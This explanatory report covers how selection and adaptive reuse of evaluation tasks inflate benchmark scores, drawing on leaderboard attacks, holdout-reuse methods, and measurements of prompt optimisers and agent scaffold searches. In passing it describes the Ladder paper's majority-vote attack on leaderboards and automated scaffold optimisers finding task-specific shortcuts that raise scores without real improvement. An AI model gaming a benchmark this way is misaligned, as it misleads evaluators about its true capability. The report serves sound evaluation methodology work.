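Suppose two configurations each solve half of 100 tasks on average. The first solves the same 50 on every run, so its score is always 50%, but it might solve 45 or 55 of another 100 tasks. The second has an even chance of solving each task, so its score varies by about 5 points from run to run, and switching to other such tasks would add no further variation. Both scores have a standard error of 5 points, but rerunning the same tasks would reveal it only for the second configuration.

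A team that picks the best of ten configurations selects for both run-to-run luck and luck in how well the tasks happen to suit the configuration. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks removes only the run-to-run luck, because the tasks haven't changed.

In the worked example, suppose the separate error of 5 points consists of 3 points of task-sampling noise and 4 points of run-to-run noise (3² + 4² = 5²). The inflation of 6.6 points divides in proportion to the variances, 9 to 16, so about 2.4 points come from the tasks and 4.2 from the run. If the team reruns the winner many times, its average lead falls from 9.0 to about 4.8 points, and half of that is still luck. The team cannot separate that luck from real improvement by doing more runs on the same tasks. The invented team that scored 58% was in this position when its reruns averaged 54% and new tasks gave 50%.

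How much a rerun removes depends on the relative size of the two noises. Run-to-run noise is considerable for agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, with three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and their standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team that ran one unchanged configuration ten times and kept the best score would gain about 2.3 points by luck.

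When two similar systems attempt the same tasks, they share most of the task-sampling noise, but each has its own run-to-run noise. Wang accordingly finds that run-to-run noise is usually the larger of the two when comparing models. Between finished models on MATH-500, task-sampling noise was typically less than half as large as run-to-run noise, or less than a fifth of the total variance. Between two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth as large. Reruns would remove nearly all the luck from comparisons between configurations that similar. At low temperatures task-sampling noise can be the larger of the two, as it was on a code-reasoning benchmark that Wang ran at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. In these comparisons, nobody had read the tasks and written fixes for them, and reruns would not remove the effect of such fixes.

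A team can also run every configuration several times before it chooses. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) shows that repeated trials divide the run-to-run variance by the number of trials but leave the variation between tasks unchanged. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) offers a measure of the benefit: the reliability of a comparison between configurations on a given task, which is the share of the variance in their scores that reflects lasting differences between them. If a single run has a reliability of R, the average of m runs has a reliability of mR / (1 + (m − 1)R).

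In the worked example, true quality and fit to the tasks each contribute a variance of 9, and run-to-run noise contributes 16. With the tasks held fixed, the reliability is 18/34, or 0.53, for one run and 0.85 for the average of five. A reliability of 0.85 means only that the ranking would mostly repeat on these tasks. The table compares five runs on the same 100 tasks with one run on 500 tasks, which takes the same number of attempts.

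| How the team scores ten configurations | Measured advantage of the winner | True advantage | Luck with the tasks | Luck with the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 9.0 points | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 7.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Repeating the runs cuts the total inflation from 6.6 to 4.1 points and leads to a better choice of configuration. It slightly increases the part that comes from the tasks, because a configuration that happens to suit these tasks is more likely to win when the runs are less noisy. Using the same attempts on new tasks reduces luck from both the runs and the tasks, and brings the inflation down to about 2 points. A team that can get more tasks should therefore prefer them to repeats, unless nearly all of its noise is run-to-run. In that case, repeats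 do almost as well and don't require writing 400 new tasks.

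## What changes when each revision learns from earlier scores?

The calculations for picking the best of many configurations assume that the team writes all of them before scoring any. In elicitation, the team usually scores a prompt, looks at the result and writes the next prompt accordingly. Scoring on the same tasks repeatedly, when each new configuration depends on earlier results, is called adaptive reuse. Researchers in adaptive data analysis, the field that studies it, have shown that luck can then raise a score much faster than if the team had written every configuration in advance. This happens because the results influence which configurations the team writes, as well as which one it picks.

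### A score that rises without learning

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate the problem with an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and a competitor can submit a list of answers and learn the percentage correct. The competitor does the following:

1. Submit 100 lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
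3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result as a new list.

The kept lists are right on about 54 questions on average, purely by luck. On any one question, a kept list is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A vote among fifty or so of them adds up these small advantages and scores about 71%. If the lists also covered 100 questions that didn't count towards the score, the vote would get only about half of those right. When Blum and Hardt tried this with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which counted, the leaderboard score was strongly biased while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%. Rounding the scores gives little protection, because their proof still holds if the organisers round to about 1.6 points on a test with 4,000 counted labels.

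The table compares the vote with simply reporting the best of the random lists, using the normal approximation and a test of 100 questions.

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 57% |
| 30 | 60% | 62% |
| 100 | 63% | 71% |
| 400 | 65% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 96% |

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives slightly lower figures for such a vote, 55% when there are a tenth as many submissions as items and 67% when there are as many submissions as items. With k submissions and n items, the error from the vote is of order √(k/n), compared with √((log k)/n) for configurations fixed in advance. Increasing the number of lists from 100 to 400 raises the vote's advantage over chance from 21 to 37 points, but raises the best list's advantage only from about 13 to 15.

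Both formulas depend on how many final lists the scores could produce. With 100 fixed lists, the scores choose among 100 possible winners. With the vote, the scores determine which lists the competitor keeps. This can happen in up to 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and each may produce a different final list, so the number of possible final lists can't be inferred from the count of 101 submissions. Replacing k with 2ᵏ in √((log k)/n) makes the logarithm proportional to k, and the result is of order √(k/n).

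Only the last of those 101 submissions depended on earlier scores. A team does something similar if it tests 20 additions to a prompt one at a time and then combines every addition that raised the score in the final version. Prompt additions don't combine as neatly as votes, so the inflation would probably be smaller. But in 21 iterations, the team has used the scores to choose one of about a million possible prompts.

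### Reusing tasks safely

The simplest remedy is to test each revision on new tasks, but this requires many more tasks. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for how many. To be 95% sure that 30 scores are all within 10 points of their true values, a team needs about 355 tasks if it fixes the configurations in advance. If each revision depends on earlier results and gets its own tasks, the team needs about 10,600 in total.

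Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The evaluators may do anything they like with the development set, but they see the held-out set only through a program. For each configuration, the program does the following:

1. It computes the development score and the held-out score.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
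3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the development score, so the evaluators learn only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers depend very little on any single held-out item, so evaluators can't fit a configuration to individual items. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the true score until the number of over-tuned configurations reaches the budget. The required number of held-out items grows only with the logarithm of the number of configurations, so evaluators could check very many configurations as long as few of them are over-tuned.

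Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 development items and 10,000 held-out items with random labels, so no method could truly beat 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst combined 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets. The ordinary held-out score was over 63%, while the score reported with Thresholdout stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. The organisers choose a step, say 5 points. If a submission beats the best reported score by more than the step, the competitor sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the competitor sees the old best score again and learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement. Most of the random lists in the voting attack would return the old score, because each new record makes the next one less likely.

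The reported score can rise only about 1/step times, which limits how many different sequences of scores a competitor can see and respond to. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the reported score stays within an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true score so far. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than order √((log k)/n), even for submissions fixed in advance. The Ladder can therefore control the extra error that comes from adapting to earlier scores, but a submission can still score best partly by luck. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the full scores.

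Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that exploits the best score the Ladder releases, and proposes releasing an estimate from resampled data instead. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers competitors with several accounts, each with its own record. The number of items needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and halving the permitted error raises it about eightfold if the number of accounts stays the same. Much the same would apply to colleagues who each keep a separate best score on the same tasks and share what they learn.

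### Why a few dozen tasks are too few

Neither guarantee is useful for a typical agent suite. With the constants in its proof, Thresholdout requires about 1.2 million held-out items to guarantee an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence across 30 configurations, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use, and they used looser settings in their experiment. With 30 submissions and a step of 7 points, the Ladder requires about 3,700 tasks to guarantee an error below 20 points. With 40 tasks, its error bound exceeds 100 points.

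These are worst-case guarantees, so the methods might work better in practice. But small suites also cause a practical problem. If a team has 60 development tasks and 40 held-out tasks, the two scores of a configuration that solves half of such tasks will differ by more than 4 points about 70% of the time, even without over-tuning. Thresholdout would soon use up its budget on ordinary sampling error. A much wider threshold would avoid this, but it would also hide an 8-point inflation, which the team wants to detect.

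Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that automatically sets its step to the standard error of the difference between two submissions. If two configurations disagree on 10 of 40 tasks, that step is about 8 points, so a new configuration must solve at least four more tasks before the Ladder reports an improvement. If a revision truly improves the agent by 5 points, the Ladder would, more often than not, report no improvement.

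*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) compares the proven guarantees for noisy answers with splitting the data into a fresh piece for each look. In theory, adding noise requires far less data, because the amount needed grows with the square root of the number of looks rather than in proportion to it. In practice, the guarantees beat splitting only when both the dataset and the number of looks were large. The paper's own method, which checks a guessed score and margin of error against held-out data, improves on the worst-case guarantees by orders of magnitude, but it can't remove ordinary sampling error, which is large with a few dozen tasks.

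### Years of reuse with little damage

If adaptive reuse were as harmful in practice as in the voting attack, popular benchmarks should have become useless long ago. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been tuning models on for almost a decade. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran old and recent models on them.

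Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test set and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set. The drop was smaller for later models, with each extra point of accuracy on the old test set going with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. Over-tuning should have made the drop largest for later models, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they show that changing how often human labellers had to agree with an image's label could move average accuracy by about 14 points.

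Over-tuning may have lowered every model's score on new images by a similar amount. That would leave the rankings intact but make the absolute scores too high.

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provides a cleaner test because it randomly divides most test sets into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and found little sign of substantial adaptive overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy.

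Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large average gaps. One had a faulty split, one had recordings from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers, since small test sets make scores noisy and easier to exploit. They suggest using at least 10,000 examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) later displayed the competitions with the largest gaps, but readers can't tell from that selection how common such gaps are.

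There are several explanations for why reuse did so little harm:

- **Similar models.** Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Such shared errors reduce the inflation.
- **Attention to records only.** Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who build only on clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.
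- **A limited choice of models.** Recht and colleagues note that researchers train their models in similar ways on the same data, so they can't produce a model to fit every accident of the test set.

A larger test set also helps. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to evaluate about 257,000 models fixed in advance, with a 95% probability that every score is within 1 percentage point of the model's true accuracy.

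These studies don't rule out an effect of adaptivity. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn isolated it by comparing random search, which ignores earlier scores, with Bayesian optimisation, which uses them to choose which machine learning settings to try next. Each method tried 250 configurations per search, with 100 searches on each of 64 datasets. Under Bayesian optimisation, later proposals were more over-tuned than earlier ones on 41 of 48 classification datasets, but on only 3 of 16 datasets where the model had to predict a number.

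On a dataset of census records, adaptive search unexpectedly increased over-tuning by a larger factor when the validation set was larger. With 5,000 validation items, the winner from Bayesian optimisation was 3.3 times as over-tuned as the winner from random search, but with 100 items it was only 1.1 times as over-tuned. Adaptivity added little on the small set because ordinary selection luck was already so large. This is somewhat reassuring for evaluators with few tasks, though both search methods saw only a single score for each configuration.

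### Small suites with open transcripts

According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), by 2024 about 10,000 scores had come from the same 100 private tasks of ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If every entry had a true score of 50% and errors were independent, selection alone would have made the best score about 19 points too high. The actual inflation is probably much lower, as on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, but it can't be calculated from the number of submissions.

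Experiments with language models suggest that this process partly limits itself. In Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, a model rewrote its own instructions after seeing four failures, and the system reused the same small set of items for selection. With 16 items, a change that replaced an already selected prompt overstated its gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points their formula gives for fresh items. When a prompt is selected partly by luck, later prompts have to beat a high score, much as they do under the Ladder. Hu and Tang did not establish that this caused the smaller overstatement, and the final scores were still well above held-out accuracy.

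Reading transcripts task by task removes most of the protection against over-tuning. Smith shows that two queries are enough for unlimited over-tuning if the answer to the first reveals the data. In his example, the first answer encodes the whole dataset in its last decimal places, and the analyst then writes a second query that fits those exact items. He admits that this seems contrived. Transcripts need no such encoding, because they contain the tasks themselves and often enough information to work out the answers.

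Suppose a team's agent solves 16 of 40 tasks, and someone reads the other 24 transcripts and adds a specific hint for each to the prompt. After this single iteration, the agent might score close to 100% on the same tasks without improving on new ones.

None of the explanations for the ImageNet and Kaggle results applies to this team. The two prompts may behave identically on new tasks, but the hints make them behave differently on the 40 tasks that supply the score. The Ladder would report the new score because the increase is larger than any sensible step. An evaluator can also write almost anything into a prompt, so the choice of configurations is hardly limited. Few honest evaluators would write such hints on purpose, but a program that revises scaffolds may find similar shortcuts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses such shortcuts to explain gains that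 failed to carry over to new tasks.

Reading transcripts is the best way to find general faults such as cut-off instructions, so banning it would be a poor response. The Kaggle results are therefore somewhat reassuring for a team that sees only total scores and has thousands of tasks, but they provide very little evidence about a team that has 40 tasks and reads every failure.

### Counting what each look reveals

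An iteration count should therefore come with a record of how much the team saw at each iteration. Dwork and colleagues reason that if everything an analyst has seen could be written in b bits (yes-or-no answers), there are at most 2ᵇ things the analyst might do next. The chance that the next score is badly misleading is then at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for a configuration fixed in advance. For a suite of 40 tasks, the limits are as follows.

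| What the team sees | Possible results of one look | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the score passed a set mark | 2 | 1 bit |
| The total score | 41 | 5.4 bits |
| Success or failure on each task | about 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |
| Full transcripts | no useful limit | no useful limit |

Under this worst-case estimate, a team needs about 35 more tasks for each bit revealed to keep the same guarantee at an error of 10 points. In principle, it can add enough tasks to cover yes-or-no answers and a few totals, but not per-task results, because each added task reveals another bit. Actual over-tuning may be far smaller, since a team can see a result without using it.

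It is sometimes practical to report results in less detail. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) presents statistical tests for developers of medical algorithms who want approval for successive changes but have little data. Coarser results give the developer fewer ways to adapt, so the possible sequences of changes form a tree that a statistician can analyse in advance. An evaluation team could likewise read transcripts freely on its development tasks but have a colleague report only totals from the validation set.

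For each look, the log should state whether the team saw a pass mark, a total, per-task results or transcripts, and how many tasks any transcripts covered. The same applies when a model or an optimiser reads the results, since a program can also fit a prompt to what it reads. In the invented log of 219 configurations, a count of two held-out looks would not show that the team read transcripts during the first and then changed the scaffold.

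## How large has the inflation been in prompt and model selection?

In theory, the score of the best of several configurations may be inflated by anywhere from a fraction of a point to tens of points. Several groups measured the inflation in 2026, mostly for programs that revise prompts automatically, because a program can repeat a whole search many times and a team of people usually can't.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

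Hu and Tang made the most thorough measurements. They had small Qwen models improve their own instructions for three kinds of task: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), matching bank customers' messages to 77 intents (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question", and repeated these steps for 20 rounds:

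1. The model reads its current instruction and four examples that it got wrong.
2. It writes four new versions of the instruction.
3. The program scores each version on a fixed set of selection items.
4. If the best version beats the current instruction, it becomes the current instruction.

Another 600 items per task supplied the held-out accuracy.

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items. First-round rewrites often helped, and on TREC 75% to 100% of them were real improvements. In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. So after the first round the program was choosing mostly among harmful changes, and with few selection items, some of these looked like improvements.

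Hu and Tang pre-registered the design and five hypotheses of their main study before the first run. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each number of selection items. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the number of selection items affected only the scoring. The table gives averages in percentage points for models with 1.5 billion (1.5B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters.

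| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The fall in inflation between 16 and 256 items was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. With 16 items, the selection score on Banking77 rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

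The other hypotheses had less support. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions, which happened on TREC but not on GSM8K. An earlier exploratory study had suggested that selecting on 16 items would make the model worse at Banking77, but the loss of 0.6 points was too small to distinguish from zero.

They also tested two stricter rules for accepting a rewrite. One used results from a pilot study to estimate whether the rewrite's true effect was positive. The other chose the best rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, runs under these rules ended 2.1 and 1.6 points below runs that kept whatever scored best. Neither difference was significant overall, but the stricter rules showed no sign of producing better instructions.

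Hu and Tang later ran an experiment closer to most evaluators' situation, since few evaluators start from a one-sentence prompt. They restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that it had already improved. With 16 selection items, the average reported gain was 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. They added half of these runs after seeing the results of the first half, so the evidence is weaker than in the pre-registered study, although both halves showed much the same pattern.

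Sixty-four fresh items are enough to correct the average reported gain over many searches, but often too few to tell whether one particular search helped. Hu and Tang scored the first instruction and the one in use after 19 rounds on 64 items that had played no part in selection. This took 128 answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a run with 16 selection items uses to score rewrites. Across 151 such runs, the selection score overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, while the estimate from the fresh items had no average bias. However, single estimates had a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points, almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points.

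### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA has a model read records of failures and write new prompts, keeps a pool of promising ones to develop further, and returns the prompt with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes its candidate instructions at the start and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which to score next. For both, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. The table shows average gains over the starting prompt across five runs. Each GEPA run had a budget of 2,250 scored answers.

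| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

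With 16 validation items, the scores that the optimisers use to choose a prompt overstated the gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2. GEPA's developers published gains measured on separate test sets, so those gains don't have this problem.

GEPA's inflation has two causes here. Scoring a prompt on 16 items uses less of the budget than scoring it on 256, so with the same total budget GEPA built a pool of 91 prompts instead of nine. The scores from 16 items were also much noisier. Yet the prompts GEPA returned were about as good on held-out items as those it returned when using 256 items, so a prompt can be good even when its score is very inflated.

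MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions with either number of items. On TREC, using more items roughly doubled MIPROv2's real gain. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

### Larger models and small development sets

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time. The tests compared GEPA with SkillOpt, a program that edits a document of advice for the model and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. The tasks came from MATH-500 and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. The selection sets had 50 or 100 items.

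GEPA's gains on MATH-500 mostly carried over to held-out problems. With DeepSeek, it gained 6.0 points on the validation set and 4.4 on 250 held-out problems, on a combined measure of accuracy, format and reliability. SkillOpt also gained 6.0 points with DeepSeek on its MATH-500 selection set, but only 0.4 on the held-out problems.

The largest reversal came from SkillOpt with Qwen on HotpotQA, where a gain of 15.6 points on the selection set became a loss of 3.2 points on 500 held-out questions. The apparent gain probably came from an unusually low starting score on the selection set, which was 62.0, whereas the plain prompt scored 82.2 on the held-out questions. The final score was not inflated, since it was 77.6 on the selection set and 78.9 on the held-out questions.

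Two other studies found smaller losses. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) followed 17 prompts edited by an optimiser. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the gain was nearly as large on test examples (2.6 points) as on validation examples (2.9), but on the other benchmarks it fell from 15.0 to 8.9. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used GEPA with only 24 validation tasks. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, the agent's average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a clear improvement but smaller than the one on the 24 tasks.

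A small development set can also fail to separate a better prompt from a worse one. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. An optimiser modelled on GEPA rewrote the agents' prompts. Two of the resulting versions each judged 16 of 24 development examples correctly, one more than the original prompts. On 120 held-out examples, the original prompts scored 53.33%, while one of these versions scored 59.17% and the other 50.83%.

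A score on 24 examples has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so such a tie is unsurprising. The 8.34-point gap probably overstates the real difference, because these two versions had the highest and lowest held-out scores of the eight configurations Ji compared. Repeated runs of the original prompts also varied by about 3.3 points. On a second set of 120 examples, the better version still beat the original by 5 points.

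### Private variants on a leaderboard

Companies also choose among versions of a model, and a public leaderboard can become the selection set. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into a score that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, much like a chess rating.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that process images. Google tested 10. The researchers could not see these variants' scores, so nobody outside the companies and the leaderboard can calculate how much any published score gained from this selection.

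To estimate the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to the leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best score rose with the number of variants, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the increase, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which made the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

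Arena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected much of this. It replied that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap. In the note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation's result depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose, and mixes luck with real differences between variants. Arena also argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help a company find its best variant. Its own simulation gave an inflation of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which it says fades as new users vote.

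The operators are right about the simulation, but a company that keeps the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise, even when the margins overlap. Each copy's score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard error is about 10 points, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. Picking the best of 27 equally good variants with the same standard error would add about 20 points by luck. The operators' figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5, which would give about 10 points for 27 variants. Both gains are small, since a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, but they can move a model a few places on the leaderboard.

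Votes cast after a company has chosen its model work like a held-out set. Adding 3,000 of them to the 3,000 used for the choice should cut the inflation by about half. Arena had been announcing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. It said that in future, if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

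Xu and colleagues estimated how much luck had raised the top score on 14 benchmarks with fixed tasks. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest, 3.86 and 3.07, came from the two benchmarks with 50 tasks, and the smallest came from one with 988. They also split each benchmark in half at random 200 times, chose the leader on one half and scored it on the other. On average, the leader's score was 2.38 points higher on the half used to choose it, though half a benchmark should show about 1.4 times as much inflation as the whole.

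### Measured and predicted sizes

A crude prediction for Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs assumes that the 80 rewrites in each run are equally good, with independent errors and a true accuracy near 50%. The winner would then score about 30 points too high on 16 items and about 8 points too high on 256. The measured inflation was well below that, at 13 to 20 points on 16 items and 1 to 5 points on 256, because the rewrites shared some of their errors and many were so harmful that they had little chance of winning by luck.

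Hu and Tang's own formula accounts for both effects, using estimates from the pilot study. It applies only to the first round, before the program has reused the selection items. For rewrites that the program accepted in that round, the formula predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items and 3.8 points with 64. The measured averages were 9.1 and 3.2. Errors were larger in some individual cases, such as Banking77, where the formula predicted 7.0 points and the measured overstatement was 12.9.

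The formula was less accurate for the optimisers. GEPA's overstatement on TREC was 26.5 points, nearly twice the predicted 14.1, and across the cases with large overstatements it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. This is probably because GEPA uses validation scores to decide which prompts to develop further as well as which one to return. MIPROv2's overstatement on TREC with 16 items was 5.5 points, below the predicted 9.0.

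None of these searches came close to the worst case for adaptive reuse, in which a competitor can reach almost any score. The model never saw the selection items in the pre-registered runs, but in the earlier exploratory runs it saw four failures from the selection set each round. With 16 items, inflation in the later rounds averaged 16.5 points in the exploratory runs and 13.6 in the pre-registered ones, after subtracting the starting instruction's offset. The difference is within the margin of error, so it's unclear how much seeing those failures adds to the inflation.

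As a different check, Giummarra and colleagues simulated how large a gain luck alone would produce in four searches with DeepSeek if no candidate were really better. GEPA's 6.0-point gain on MATH-500 exceeded 95% of the simulated gains, and it was the only one of the four that clearly carried over. SkillOpt also gained 6.0 points, but its search had tried more candidates on fewer items, and the median simulated gain for that search was 6.2 points. Four searches are too few to make this a reliable test, but the contrast shows why the strength of the evidence from a given gain can depend heavily on the search that produced it.

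Much of the most detailed evidence comes from small models. The pre-registered runs used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the model that did the tasks for GEPA and MIPROv2 had 4 billion. Model size may matter less than it seems, since the inflation depends mainly on the number of items and candidates. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions for the smallest model, inflation was still 14 to 22 points with 16 items and no more than about 4 with 256. The type of task is a more serious limitation, because Hu and Tang tested no agents or programming tasks. Agents' results vary more from run to run, which would probably increase the inflation.

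## Do agent scaffolds tuned on a benchmark help on new tasks?

Hu and Tang tuned short instructions for small models, but an agent's scaffold has much more to tune. Since early 2026, several groups have had agents tune scaffolds automatically, an approach called harness evolution. Some have tested the resulting scaffolds on tasks not used in the tuning, where the gains range from nothing to about 10 points.

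### How an automated search works

An automated search repeats what the LangChain team did when it raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench, but with less human work. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. A typical search repeats these steps:

1. An agent called the proposer reads the records of earlier runs, along with the code and scores of the scaffolds that produced them.
2. It works out why tasks failed and edits the scaffold or writes a new one.
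3. A program runs the new scaffold on the search tasks and scores it.
4. The program keeps the change if it helped and drops it if not. Some systems store every version and pick the best at the end.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to propose scaffolds. A typical run took a few hours and scored about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds, which counts as about 60 iterations rather than 20.

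The proposer also reads more than a person could, opening a median of 82 files per round in the most demanding setting. This reading seems to help a great deal. In a text classification test, the median scaffold scored 50.0% on the search tasks when the proposer could read full records, and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. But as with human teams, reading full records also makes over-tuning easier.

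### Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench 2

For their coding experiment, Lee and colleagues searched for scaffolds using all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and reported the score on the same tasks. They describe this as a discovery problem, where the aim is to find a scaffold that does well on a hard and contested benchmark. They note that other teams also tune on these tasks, and that the benchmark is so small and expensive that splitting it would weaken the search. To check for overfitting, they read the scaffolds and searched the code for task-specific text.

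With Claude Opus 4.6, the best scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two scaffolds the search started from. That difference is one or two tasks, and a search that scores dozens of candidates could easily gain that many by luck. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the lead over Terminus-KIRA was 3.9 points. The check for task-specific text would catch a scaffold that names a task, but not one with a general-sounding rule that happens to suit these 89 tasks.

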